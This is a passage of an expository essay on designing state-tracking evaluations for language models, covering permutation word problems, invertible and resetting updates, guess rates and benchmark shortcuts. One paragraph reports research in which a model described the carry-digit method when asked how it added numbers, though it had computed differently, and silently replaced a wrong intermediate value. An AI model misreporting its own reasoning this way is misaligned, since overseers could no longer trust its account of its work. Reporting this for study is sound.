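# Evaluation Tasks in Which Every Step Matters: Permutations, Automata and the Limits of Shortcuts

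## States, updates and shortcuts

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, informally define state tracking as determining the state of some world after a sequence of updates given in a text. Following a story, evaluating code and keeping up with a chess game all involve state tracking, so researchers use it to evaluate language models.

Two such tasks can look alike but differ in how much of the list a solver needs. In some, the answer can't be determined if any update is missing, while in others the last line alone determines it, and a model that ignored everything earlier would get full marks. A high score therefore means something different in each case. Telling the two kinds apart requires a few terms, most of which can be explained with the shell game.

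### Three cups and three swaps

In the shell game, an operator puts a ball under one of three identical cups and slides them around in plain view. The player then has to point to the cup with the ball. We label the cups A, B and C, though the player can't see the labels, and number their positions 1 to 3 from left to right. The ball is under A.

| Step | Update | Arrangement afterwards | Place of the ball |
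|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | ABC | 1 |
| 1 | Swap places 1 and 2 | BAC | 2 |
| 2 | Swap places 2 and 3 | BCA | 3 |
| 3 | Swap places 1 and 3 | ACB | 1 |

The arrangement of the cups is the *state*, meaning everything about the tracked system that can affect what happens next. Each swap is an *update*, or step, which turns the current state into the next. The player has to report only the place of the ball, and the *readout* extracts this from the final state. Starting from state s_0, each update f_t produces the next state, s_t = f_t(s_{t-1}). After n updates, the readout r gives the answer, r(s_n). Here n is 3, s_3 is ACB and the answer is place 1.

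The ball is back where it started, so a player who missed every swap might still point to the right cup. But leaving out any one of the swaps would have changed where the ball ended. Without the first swap it would have ended at place 3, without the second at place 2, and without the third at place 3.

The information the state must contain depends on how the updates are worded. If every instruction names positions, the player can forget the other two cups and follow the ball alone. If the operator announces "swap cup A with cup C", knowing the ball's position is not enough, because its next position depends on where cup C is. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction for people standing in a line, contrasting an update that names two people with one that addresses whoever stands in positions 3 and 1. The full arrangement works as the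 state under either wording.

An *automaton* is a machine with finitely many states and a fixed rule that gives the next state for each input symbol. Three cups have only six arrangements, so the rule for the shell game fits in a small table.

| Current state | Swap 1 and 2 | Swap 2 and 3 | Swap 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | BAC | ACB | CBA |
| ACB | CAB | ABC | BCA |
| BAC | ABC | BCA | CAB |
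| BCA | CBA | BAC | ACB |
| CAB | ACB | CBA | BAC |
| CBA | BCA | CAB | ABC |

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) call such a table without a readout a semiautomaton. Adding a map from states to outputs makes it an automaton. They write the rule as a single function of the previous state and the input symbol, while the notation above treats each column as a separate function, but the two forms are equivalent. Merrill and colleagues give a still smaller example, a world with one light switch, which has two states and two inputs, "flip" and "do nothing".

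### Order and undoing

A *permutation* is a rearrangement of a fixed set of items in which every item goes to exactly one place and no two items go to the same place. A swap is the simplest kind. Carrying out one permutation after another gives another permutation, and this operation is called *composition*.

The order of permutations usually matters. If the cups start as ABC, swapping places 1 and 2 gives BAC, and then swapping places 2 and 3 gives BCA, so the ball under A ends at place 3. Making the same swaps in the opposite order gives ACB and then CAB, so the ball ends at place 2. A player who remembers which swaps the operator made, but not their order, therefore can't tell where the ball is. The light switch requires less memory, because its final position depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even.

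Mathematicians normally write the earlier operation on the right, so f_2 ∘ f_1 means "first f_1, then f_2". Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, instead put the earlier one on the left, because language models read their input from left to right. In one of their examples, the string 42315 stands for the permutation that sends the first of five objects to the fourth place, the second to the second place, and so on. Applying 42315 and then 12534 turns ABCDE into DBAEC, while the reverse order gives EBDAC. Computing the product of a sequence of permutations is called the *word problem* for the set they come from. The set that researchers study most is S5, which contains all 120 permutations of five objects.

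Every permutation also has an inverse, a permutation that undoes it. The inverse of a swap is the same swap. In the table, each column contains all six arrangements exactly once, so different states before a swap are still different after it. Anyone who knows the update and the new state can therefore work out the old one. An update with this property is *invertible*.

Now compare a short computer program:

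```
x = 9
x = 4
x = 7
x = 2
```

The first line gives x a value and the next three overwrite it. The state is the value of x, and a reader can tell from the last line alone that it ends as 2. A table for "x = 2" like the one for the cups would have 2 in every row of its column. An update that sends at least two different states to the same state is *many-to-one*, and one that produces the same state whatever came before is a *reset*. After a reset, nobody can recover the earlier value from the state.

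This does not work with the cups. Someone who saw only the last swap, of places 1 and 3, would know nothing about where the ball is, because it could have been anywhere before the swap and so could be anywhere after it.

The difference lies in the kind of update, not in whether the task involves cups or code. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts the things a program can do to a variable into four kinds. A line can set a constant permanently, replace an old value with a new one, compute a new value from the old (x = x + 3), or refer to another variable, as when x and y swap values. Subtracting 3 undoes the addition and a second swap undoes the first, but nothing undoes the replacement. Two similar-looking programs of equal length in the same language can therefore put very different demands on a solver.

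### What counts as a shortcut

Whether reading only the last line of the program counts as cheating depends on what the score is meant to show. If the evaluation tests whether a model knows that an assignment replaces the old value, reading the last line is the right method, and a competent programmer would do the same. If its designers present the score as evidence that the model can follow a long history, reading only the last line is a *shortcut*, a way of getting the answer without the computation the evaluation is supposed to measure.

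In machine learning, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. In one of their examples, rats appeared to find their way through a maze by small differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. An experiment on smell would have counted the same solution as a success, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

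Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, audited the cup games in the Perception Test, a benchmark of real video recordings. They found that in many clips the cups were transparent or looked different from one another, so a model could pick out the right cup from a single frame without following any swap. Gemini-3-Pro scored 80% before they filtered the clips, but only 31% on the 65 clips with three identical opaque cups and at least one swap, where guessing gives 33%. The 80% is therefore little evidence that the model tracked the cups.

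Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, apply the same idea to science questions and judge a strategy by its role in the solution. They consider trying out candidate roots of an equation legitimate where trial is an accepted method and the search covers every candidate. They call it a "hack" where the problem calls for a derivation and the solver never rules out the other candidates. One of their examples asks for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model estimated the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied candidates together until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack. That verdict seems open to question, because a number has only one prime factorisation, so the final check proves the answer correct. The verdict has to rest entirely on the claim that the problem tests number theory and not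 search, a distinction that wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted the six primes.

A shortcut can also be the ability that a test is meant to measure. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can use number sense to simplify a calculation, such as by computing 98 × 14 as (100 − 2) × 14. A model that uses long multiplication also gets 1,372, but it has not shown this ability.

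Psychologists have long discussed this as a question of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes an influential account in which validity depends on the evidence and assumptions that connect a measurement with its interpretation and use. A shortcut invalidates one of those assumptions without changing the measurement.

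Liu, Ash and colleagues use "shortcut" in a narrower, technical sense, to mean a neural network that gives exactly the right states for every input of a given length, with far fewer layers than there are steps. Such a network doesn't necessarily exploit a flaw in a test. It takes a shortcut in the wider sense only if someone has claimed that right answers show step-by-step computation.

### Direct answers and chains of thought

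A language model produces its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the usual design, the model outputs one token at a time, taking the whole sequence so far as input for the next (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*). Given the three swaps, a model can answer "place 1" directly, or it can first write the order of the cups after each swap (BAC, BCA, ACB) and then give the place. Intermediate text written before the answer is called a *chain of thought*.

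When a transformer (the standard type of network behind language models) produces a single token, it performs many operations in parallel but only a limited number one after another. Each arrangement it writes down becomes input for the tokens that follow, so a long calculation can continue past that limit.

The final answer, though, is "place 1" in either case, and many procedures lead to it. The obvious one works out the three arrangements in turn. Another combines the last two swaps first. Swapping places 2 and 3 and then places 1 and 3 turns any row XYZ into YZX, and a solver can work this out before looking at the first swap. Applying this rule to BAC gives ACB, so the solver uses all three swaps and gets the right answer without ever forming the arrangement BCA. A third solver says "place 1" because the ball started there, and is right only by luck. Li and colleagues describe four algorithms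 that reach the same answers to permutation tasks in different ways, and they had to examine the internal activity of trained models to find out which one a model was using.

A written chain of thought does not settle the matter either. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases in which the text does not match the computation. To add 36 and 59, the model Claude 3.5 Haiku combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. The model gave that description on request, and working that a model writes before it answers may be more closely tied to the result. But this working can also be misleading. A model can write down a wrong intermediate value, say 16 for the long side of a triangle,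 and then continue with the correct 13 without mentioning the change.

### Three properties to keep apart

The sentence "this task needs step-by-step reasoning" can therefore mean at least three things.

"Every step matters" can mean that the answer cannot be determined if any step is unknown. This property, called *step dependence*, belongs to the task regardless of the solver. The shell game has this property, unlike the overwritten variable example.

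"Every step matters" can also mean that the computation must run in sequence. This is a much stronger claim, because it says that no possible method can finish with only a few operations one after another. The light switch shows that step dependence does not imply this. Missing a single flip reverses the answer, yet eight people could each count the flips in an eighth of the list and add up their results. Nor does having to run in sequence imply step dependence, since such a calculation may contain a line that never affects the result.

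The sentence can also mean that a particular model ran the computation step by step. A model might work through "x = 4", "x = 7" and "x = 2" in order although only the last line matters, and another might track the cups correctly by combining swaps in pairs. A proof about the task can establish step dependence, and complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, bears on whether a method must be sequential. Finding out what the model did requires examining its internal activity, or altering its intermediate work and checking whether the answer changes.

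## When an answer depends on every step

Even if nobody can determine an answer while one step is unknown, we still need to ask whether a different step would have changed the answer on this particular list. We also need to ask how well a solver could do by guessing, since one who can't determine the answer may still be right nine times in ten. Each question needs its own definition and proof.

### Two kinds of dependence

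An answer depends *counterfactually* on step t if replacing f_t with some other permitted update, while leaving the rest of the list unchanged, would change the answer. This is a property of the individual list and does not depend on the solver.

For questions about strings of bits, computer scientists count such positions under the name *sensitivity*. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, define the sensitivity of a function f at an input x as the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the output:

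s(f, x) = |{ i : f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped) }|

Parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, has the highest possible sensitivity, because every flip changes the answer. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) describes it as a problem "where every single input bit matters". For AND, the question of whether all the bits are 1, sensitivity depends on the string. Among ten-bit strings, it is 10 when all the bits are 1, 1 when there is a single 0, and 0 when there are more, because changing one bit can't make the whole string 1s. The average over all 1,024 strings is about 0.02, compared with 10 for parity, so on a typical string no single flip changes the answer to AND.

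*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* applies the same count to programs, where it is the number of steps at which changing a value could alter the output. On average, the count is low when lines overwrite variables and much higher when they increment or swap them.

An answer depends *statistically* on step t, at guess rate p, if no solver that lacks only the update f_t can be right with probability greater than p. The solver knows how the generator produces lists at random, where the state starts and every other update, and it has unlimited computing time. For ten random bits with one hidden, the guess rate is 1/2 for parity and 1,023/1,024 for AND, where "no" is nearly always right. A guess rate can't be interpreted without knowing the generator, whereas counterfactual dependence needs only the list and the set of permitted updates.

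### Invertible updates keep two histories apart

If every later update is invertible and the answer is the full final state, then any change to the state at step t changes the answer. If an update g replaces f_t and g(s_{t-1}) ≠ f_t(s_{t-1}), the original and altered histories differ after step t. Both then apply the same update, f_{t+1}. Because it is invertible, it sends different states to different states, so the histories still differ after step t+1. The same holds for every update up to f_n, so the final states, and therefore the answers, differ.

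The proof places no condition on f_t or the steps before it. For example, if a program starts with the reset "x = 9" and continues with additions and subtractions, the constant 9 still affects the result. The proof does require the answer to be the full state, because a question about only one item can have the same answer for two different final states.

Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gives an unusually long example. A small language model read events one at a time, each a permutation of five items, while an ordinary program composed the permutations exactly. In one run of 43,687 events, the model misread only event 278, and the recorded state was wrong from that position to the end, 43,410 positions in all. Applying the same invertible update to two different states leaves them different, so only another misreading could have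 corrected the recorded state.

The proof also requires that the replacement change the result at the step where it occurs, and a different instruction doesn't always do that. In Rahmani (2026), *Debugging Code World Models*, each line of a program reassigns all the variables at once. One example starts with a, b and c equal to 6, 6 and 8. After the line "a, b, c = b, c, a" the values are 6, 8, 6, and the next line, "a, b, c = b, a, c", makes them 8, 6, 6. But "a, b, c = b, c, a" in that place would also have made them 8, 6, 6, because two of the variables held the same number. The two instructions are different permutations, yet all later values would be the same whichever one the program ran. This can't happen when the values are distinct, because different permutations then give different arrangements.

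### A missing step that could be anything

Even when an answer depends on every step, a solver may be able to guess a missing one. Suppose a generator writes "swap places 1 and 2" on 99 lines out of 100 and some other swap on the rest. Changing any line would change the answer, but a solver who has lost a line can assume it was the usual swap and be right 99% of the time. To rule this out, the missing step has to be unpredictable.

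A *group* is a set of operations that contains the result of composing any two of them, the inverse of each, and the *identity*, which changes nothing. Let G be a group with |G| elements, and let the task be to find the product of n of them. Suppose the generator draws each step uniformly from G and independently of the others. If the solver lacks step t, write g for the missing element, A for the product of the steps before it and B for the product of those after it. Reading from left to right in the order of the steps, the answer is

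P = A g B

The solver knows A and B. Each possible answer P comes from exactly one g, namely A⁻¹ P B⁻¹. All |G| values of g are equally likely, whatever A and B are, so all |G| answers are equally likely too. Any guess is therefore right with probability 1/|G|.

The steps after g can't restore any information, since they only relabel the possibilities. *Total variation cutoff for the transpose top-2 with random shuffle* (2018) shows the corresponding fact about shuffling in a one-line calculation. A uniform distribution on a finite group stays uniform after another random step, whatever that step's probabilities.

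The one-time pad, an encryption method, works for the same reason. The sender adds a random key to the message, bit by bit, and transmits the sum. An eavesdropper without the key sees a string that every message of that length could have produced with equal probability. In the product A g B, the missing step acts as the key and hides the contribution of all the other steps.

The comparison also shows which conditions are essential. A key must be uniform and independent of the message, but the message can be anything. Likewise, only the missing step has to be uniform and independent of the rest, and the known steps can follow any pattern. For the proof to hold whichever step is missing, though, every step must be uniform and independent of all the others.

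The result can fail when steps depend on each other. If a generator ends every list by undoing its first step, a solver who has lost the first step can work it out from the last. But some dependence is harmless. Gowers and Viola (2018) note in *Interleaved group products* that group products can be "randomly self-reduced", a property used in cryptography. Two neighbouring steps g and h can be replaced with g r and r⁻¹ h, where r is a random element. The product is unchanged, but each new step alone is uniformly random. If this is done with a fresh r at every join in a list of n steps, any n − 1 of the new steps are independent and uniform, and together they carry no information about the product. A designer can therefore fix the answer beforehand and still make every step necessary.

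### Five people in five rooms

Lee's test documents assign five people to five rooms and then list swaps in the form "X and Y swapped rooms". The final question is which room each person is in. Swaps can produce all 120 arrangements, so the task is a word problem for S5.

In the first case, each line is a complete reshuffle, drawn uniformly from all 120 permutations. The proof above applies, and a solver who lacks one line has a guess rate of 1/120, or 0.83%. In an early pilot in Lee's work, silently skipping the events that the model had read with low confidence cut the share of correct final states from 80.2% to about this rate, between 0.5% and 1.5%. Skipping an event amounts to guessing that nothing happened, which is usually a worse guess than the uncertain reading.

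Five people form ten pairs, so a random swap has ten possible values instead of 120. If one line is missing, the ten possible swaps lead to ten different final arrangements, all equally likely. The answer still depends counterfactually on the missing line, but a solver without it has a 1/10 chance of guessing right, twelve times the chance with 120 possible values.

One might expect two missing swaps to be much worse than one. There are 100 equally likely ordered pairs of swaps:

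- In 10 of them the same two people swap twice, and nothing changes.
- In 60 the swaps share one person, so that three people rotate. There are 20 such rotations, with a probability of 3% each.
- In 30 the swaps involve four different people. There are 15 such double swaps, with a probability of 2% each.

The best guess is that the two swaps cancelled, and it is right one time in ten. The number of possible final arrangements has risen from 10 to 36, but the chance of guessing correctly has not changed.

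The two missing lines need not be next to each other. Suppose the first missing swap was between Alice and Bob, and a known line then has Bob swapping with Carl. Alice and Carl now hold the rooms that the first swap affected, so the second missing swap must be between them for everyone to end up where the known lines alone would put them. The known lines in between change which pair would cancel the first swap, but exactly one of the ten pairs still does. So the solver should ignore both gaps and give the result of the known lines.

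That cancellation is the best bet holds far beyond this example. Bernstein (2013), in *Likelihood Orders for some Random Walks on the Symmetric Group*, cites an argument by Diaconis and Isaacs that after an even number of random steps the identity is the likeliest outcome, in any group, provided that each step is as likely as its inverse. Bernstein also states a formula for the exact probability of every permutation after t steps. For random swaps of five items and an even number m of missing swaps, it gives the guess rate

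p(m) = (1/60) × (1 + 16/2^m + 25/5^m)

The guess rate is the same for an odd number of missing swaps as for the next even number. One more swap cancels the missing ones only if they combine into a single swap and the new swap repeats it. Each of the ten possible single swaps is equally likely, so the chance of cancelling equals the chance that the original missing swaps combine into one particular single swap.

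| Missing swaps | Best guess about their combined effect | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any one swap | 10% |
| 2 | none | 10% |
| 3 | any one swap | 3.4% |
| 4 | none | 3.4% |
| 6 | none | 2.1% |
| 10 | none | 1.69% |
| Very many | any arrangement of the right parity | 1.67% |

The last row is 1/60 rather than 1/120 because of parity. A permutation is even or odd according to whether an even or odd number of swaps produces it. *Quantum Stochastic Walks on the Permutation Group* (2026) describes how random swapping makes the permutation alternate between the 60 even and the 60 odd ones at every step. A solver who knows how many lines are missing therefore knows which half contains the answer. The solver can work out that number if the lines are numbered, as they are in Lee's documents.

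The number of swaps needed to reach this limit grows with the number of items. Teyssier (2026), in *Cutoff profiles for conjugacy invariant random walks on symmetric groups*, calculates that a deck of 52 cards takes between 187 and 191 random swaps to come within 1% of a uniform distribution over the permutations of the right parity. A single missing swap is also harder to guess with 52 cards, because they form 1,326 pairs.

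It is easy to overlook parity when calculating chance accuracy. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) uses swaps of four letters in four boxes and puts chance accuracy at 1/24 because there are 24 possible arrangements. But the problems contain 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 or 24 swaps, all even numbers, so only 12 arrangements can be the answer. Guessing among those 12 gives an accuracy of 1/12. On the two-swap problems, answering with the starting arrangement gives an accuracy of 1/6 if the generator draws swaps uniformly and independently.

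Small choices in the generator also affect the guess rate. The card shuffle that Teyssier's work goes back to picks two cards independently, so it sometimes picks the same card twice and does nothing. A room generator written that way would do nothing on one line in five. The guess rate would then be 20% for one missing line, but would fall to 1/120 for very many missing lines, because the parity would no longer be known. If the designer instead forbids the same swap twice in a row to avoid repetition, two adjacent missing swaps can no longer cancel, which lowers their guess rate from 10% to about 4%. But a single missing swap then can't equal either of its neighbours, and if those differ, its guess rate rises from 10% to 12.5%.

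### Other systems that lose nothing

Many systems that don't use swaps also have invertible updates. The last column of this table gives the guess rate when one update, drawn uniformly from the whole group, is missing.

| System | Update | How to undo it | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 10 | Add a digit, keep the last digit of the sum | Subtract the digit | 1/10 |
| XOR on strings of b bits | Flip the bits at chosen positions | Flip them again | 1/2^b |
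| Permutations of five items | Rearrange | Apply the inverse permutation | 1/120 |
| 2×2 matrices modulo 5 with determinant 1 | Multiply by such a matrix | Multiply by its inverse | 1/120 |
| Rubik's cube | Apply any sequence of turns | Reverse the turns in the opposite order | about 1/(4.3 × 10¹⁹) |

*Modular addition* is the easiest task to follow by hand. One example in *Tasklets* (2026), a set of small tests for language model architectures, begins 2, 7, 5, 9, and its running totals modulo 10 are 2, 9, 4, 3. Omitting the 7 would put every later total off by 7, modulo 10.

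The same test suite includes products of 128 elements of A5, the group of 60 even permutations of five items. Merrill and colleagues also used A5, comparing it with two other groups of 60 elements, one of which is addition modulo 60. The guess rate is 1/60 for all three groups because it depends only on group size, so it does not measure how hard the products are to compute.

*XOR* compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. On single bits, it works like a light switch, where a 1 flips the state. The one-time pad normally uses XOR on longer strings.

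For *invertible matrices*, the state may be either the product of the matrices or a vector that they act on. There are 120 matrices of the kind in the table but only 24 non-zero vectors with two entries modulo 5. If the answer is only the final value of one non-zero vector and one uniformly random matrix is missing, those 24 vectors are equally likely, so the guess rate is 1/24.

With matrices, the answer can also be hard to predict when a solver knows something about every step. Gowers and Viola consider steps that are each uniform over only a fixed fraction of a group. With two such steps, the solver can sometimes rule out an answer. For example, the product is never the identity if the second step is never the inverse of the first. In addition modulo a prime p, this can happen even with three steps, since three numbers between 0 and p/4 never add up to p − 1. But for three independent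 steps in the group of 2×2 matrices with determinant 1 over a large finite field, the product is nearly uniform, so the solver knows almost as little about the answer as if one step were wholly unknown.

The *Rubik's cube* has far more states than any of these. *CubeBench* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test planning and describes its moves as permutations of 54 coloured stickers, with twelve quarter turns that come in opposite pairs. The tiny guess rate in the table applies when the missing update could be any scramble. If it is a single random quarter turn, the guess rate is 1/12. Two missing quarter turns in a row also give 1/12, because one can guess that they cancel, as with the rooms. When a long scramble separates them, however, usually no quarter turn cancels the first, the 144 possible pairs generally lead to 144 different cubes, and the guess rate drops to 1/144. Separating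 two missing swaps doesn't lower the guess rate in this way, because any known rearrangement turns a swap of one pair into a swap of another.

A *cellular automaton* is a row or grid of cells that all change at once, each according to its own value and those of its neighbours. It is reversible if every configuration has exactly one predecessor. One standard construction keeps the last two rows as its state and obtains the next row by applying some rule to the current row and XORing the result with the previous row. XORing that same result with the next row recovers the previous row, so the construction is reversible even when the rule itself is not. The proof for invertible updates therefore applies, and changing one cell at any time changes the final state. The proof about guessing does not apply, because the same fixed rule is used at every step and there is no random instruction to miss.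 To obtain a guess rate, a designer would have to add random instructions, for instance by choosing randomly among several reversible rules at each step.

### Steps that do nothing and updates that merge

An invertible chain may contain the identity, a step that leaves everybody where they are. Among uniform draws from S5, this is one step in 120, or about eight in a list of 1,000. Deleting such a line doesn't change the answer, so in a test that deletes lines it would appear not to matter. But a solver who can't read the line doesn't know that it is the identity, and any other permutation would have changed the answer. This is why both definitions involve replacing a step or not knowing it, rather than removing it. If the solver knows beforehand that a line can't affect the rooms, as with "Alice looked out of the window", the answer doesn't depend on it in either sense, because there is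 only one thing the line could do.

Even when an answer depends on every step, a solver may not need all the information in each one. If Alice and Bob swap on line 40 and swap back on line 41, the answer depends on each line separately, but a solver who knows only that the two lines are identical can skip both, because the swaps cancel no matter who swapped.

An answer can depend on every step even when the updates are not invertible. A visitor counter that stops at 999 is one example. Pressing it takes both 998 and 999 to 999, so the update is many-to-one. But if the counter starts at 0 and follows a list of fifty lines, each either "press" or "don't press", it never passes 50. It therefore never reaches the states that merge, and every line affects the total.

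Hash functions are a more important case, and a less tidy one. MD5 turns a message of any length into a digest of 128 bits. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had a language model carry it out through a long series of tool calls. For a short message, MD5 applies 64 rounds to a state of four 32-bit words, a, b, c and d. Each round combines b, c and d into a number f and then computes

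b′ = b + ((a + f + K[i] + M[g]) <<< s[i])

Here K[i] is a constant, M[g] is one of the sixteen words of the message, "<<< s[i]" rotates the bits by s[i] places, and the additions are modulo 2³². The next round starts from (d, b′, b, c).

MD5 as a whole is many-to-one, since messages of 55 bytes alone outnumber the digests by a factor of 2³¹². But anyone who has the message can invert a single round, because the new state still contains the words b, c and d, and subtracting and rotating backwards recovers a. An error in the state at any one of the 64 rounds therefore always changes the digest. A change to the message might not, because each message word enters four rounds and the effects could in principle cancel.

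For longer messages, the updates themselves are probably many-to-one. MD5 processes such a message in blocks, and after each block it adds the result of the 64 rounds to the state from before the block, so two different earlier states could give the same later one. If this update behaves like a random function, it never reaches about 37% of the possible states, so it must merge some states, and the proof for invertible updates fails. But any two particular states would merge with a probability of only about 1 in 2¹²⁸, and nobody knows how to compute a given message's digest without processing every block.

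Pai and Xian go further and write that MD5 has "no exploitable structure", which is too strong as a general statement. Since 2004 cryptographers have known how to construct pairs of different messages with the same digest, and swapping them leaves the answer unchanged. These collisions don't let a solver skip a round for a message that somebody else has chosen, so the narrower claim that a solver has to work through the steps still holds. However, that claim is based on there being no known shortcut, whereas for the five rooms there is a proof.

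## Updates that erase the past

If two histories reach the same state and the same updates follow, they end with the same answer. Many-to-one updates can map different states to the same state, which invertible updates never do. Once later updates have mapped every state that an early step could have produced to the same state, that step has no effect on the answer.

### How possible states merge

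Suppose Alice is in one of four rooms around a courtyard, numbered 1 to 4 clockwise, and nobody knows which. The instruction "move on" sends her one room clockwise, and from room 4 back to room 1. It is invertible, because her previous room can always be worked out from her new one. The instruction "clear room 1" sends her to room 2 if she is in room 1 and otherwise does nothing. It is many-to-one, because she ends up in room 2 whether she started in room 1 or room 2, and nobody can tell afterwards which it was.

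| Next instruction | Rooms she could be in afterwards | Information about her starting room |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 bits |
| Clear room 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 1.5 bits |
| Move on, three times | 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 bits |
| Clear room 1 | 2, 3 | 0.81 bits |
| Move on, three times | 1, 2 | 0.81 bits |
| Clear room 1 | 2 | 0 bits |

Each possible room leads to exactly one room after the next instruction, so the number of possible rooms can only stay the same or fall. Szykuła (2026), in *Synchronizing Automata*, calls the set of states that remain possible the *image*, and says that a sequence of instructions compresses a set if the image is smaller than the set.

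When a solver reads a list of updates backwards from the end, each extra line can remove possible final states but never add one. Any state that the last eleven updates can produce can also be produced by the last ten, because the eleventh from the end can only restrict the states from which the other ten start. Once only one possible final state is left, the solver can stop reading and be certain of the answer.

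The last column of the table shows how much information Alice's current room carries about her starting room, if all four starting rooms were equally likely. This amount never increases, which is an example of the *data-processing inequality*. If someone learns about an event only through a report, no processing of the report can reveal more about the event than the report did. In symbols, if X affects Z only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is the information that one variable carries about the other. An invertible update preserves all the information in the state, a reset removes all of it, and other many-to-one updates can remove part. The inequality still holds if an instruction says "Alice returns to the room where she began". Her starting room can then affect what happens next, so it is part of the state.

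### Sequences that act as a reset

Neither of Alice's two instructions is a reset on its own, but the sequence of nine in the table acts as one. A sequence that takes every state to the same state is a *reset word*, or synchronizing word, and an automaton that has one is *synchronizing*. Alice's courtyard belongs to a family of automata that Jan Černý introduced. *List of Results on the Černý Conjecture and Reset Thresholds* (2025) gives Černý's result that the shortest reset word for the member with n states has (n − 1)² instructions, which is nine for four states. The Černý conjecture, which remains open, is that every synchronizing automaton with n states has a reset word no longer than that. The best proven upper bound is much higher, at about 0.165n³.

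It is easier to find out whether an automaton is synchronizing at all. As Szykuła notes, an automaton is synchronizing if every pair of states has some sequence that merges it. Such sequences can be used to merge two of the possible states, then two of those that remain, and so on until one is left. A computer can check all the pairs in time proportional to the square of the number of states. A permutation task fails the check at once because no pair ever merges.

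Suppose an automaton has n states and two instructions, with the next state for each state and instruction chosen at random. Szykuła reports a proof by Chapuy and Perarnau that, when n is large, such an automaton almost certainly has a reset word of length at most proportional to √n log n. A reset word is a sequence of instructions that takes every state to the same state. A designer who chooses the rules for a state-tracking task at random should therefore expect later steps to erase the effect of early ones.

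However, a single many-to-one instruction does not guarantee this. Suppose the courtyard also has a light switch and a third instruction, "flip the switch". The state now consists of a room and a switch position, which makes eight possibilities. The nine instructions still bring Alice to room 2, but the switch could be on or off, and no sequence can merge those two cases. The state after those instructions no longer depends on where Alice started, but it still depends on every earlier flip of the switch.

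### What the last few steps settle

Suppose each line of a long list is a reset with probability p, independently of the others. A solver who sees only the last k lines can look for the most recent reset among them, take the state it produces and apply the lines that follow. This fails only if none of the k lines is a reset, which has probability (1 − p)^k. The last k lines therefore settle the answer with probability

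1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2 and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The formula does not depend on the length of the list, so the last ten lines would still determine 89% of the answers if a designer extended the list from 50 lines to 50,000.

The *recent-steps baseline* is the best accuracy possible for a solver who sees only the last k lines. It is slightly higher than the probability that those lines contain a reset, because the solver can guess when they don't. If ten values are then equally likely, guessing raises accuracy from 89.3% to 90.3%. The baseline can be higher still if lines that are not resets can combine to act as a reset, as Alice's instructions do.

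The same formula applies to a program with five variables in which every line assigns a random constant to a randomly chosen variable. If the question is about one variable, each line has a one-in-five chance of overwriting it, so p is again 0.2. A short window is less useful if the question is about all five variables, since the window must then contain an assignment to each.

| Lines seen | Settles one chosen variable | Settles all five |
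|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 4% |
| 10 | 89% | 52% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 94% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 99.4% |

Adding variables also lengthens the window. With fifty variables and one of them queried, a solver needs about 110 lines instead of ten to settle 89% of the answers. But the window still doesn't grow with the length of the program.

In such a program, the answer depends counterfactually on the last assignment to the queried variable and on every line after it, since any of those lines could have overwritten the variable. That is 1/p lines on average, or five. Changing any earlier line does not affect the answer.

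The formula assumes that the solver sees only updates. If the text also shows intermediate states, a short window can be enough even when nothing erases the past. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that cycles through n states and prints one bit in each. The updates are invertible, so they erase nothing, but roughly log n recent bits are enough to work out the position in the cycle and predict the next bit.

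More generally, Sharan and colleagues prove that for a process with n hidden states, a predictor that uses only the last (log n)/ε observations has an average error within ε of the best possible predictor's. Using a short window adds error only when an observation reveals something about the past that the window did not contain, and there are at most log n units of such information to reveal. They conclude that average error is a poor measure of long-range memory, and suggest scoring predictions only at chosen times.

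### Random updates merge quickly

Many updates lose some information without being resets. Suppose that each update is drawn uniformly from all nⁿ functions on n states. Only n of these functions are resets, so with ten states the chance that a given update is a reset is one in a billion. Even so, the updates soon combine into a reset. *The Conclave Process* (Benjamini, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which models voting in papal elections, cites the result that for large n the composition becomes constant after about 2n updates on average.

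The figure follows from the chance that states merge at each step. Suppose m states are still possible. For the next update to keep them apart, it must send the second to a different place from the first, the third to a different place from both, and so on. Goh, Hitczenko and Schmutz (2018), in *Iterating Random Functions on a Finite Set*, give the probability of this as

(1 − 1/n)(1 − 2/n) … (1 − (m − 1)/n)

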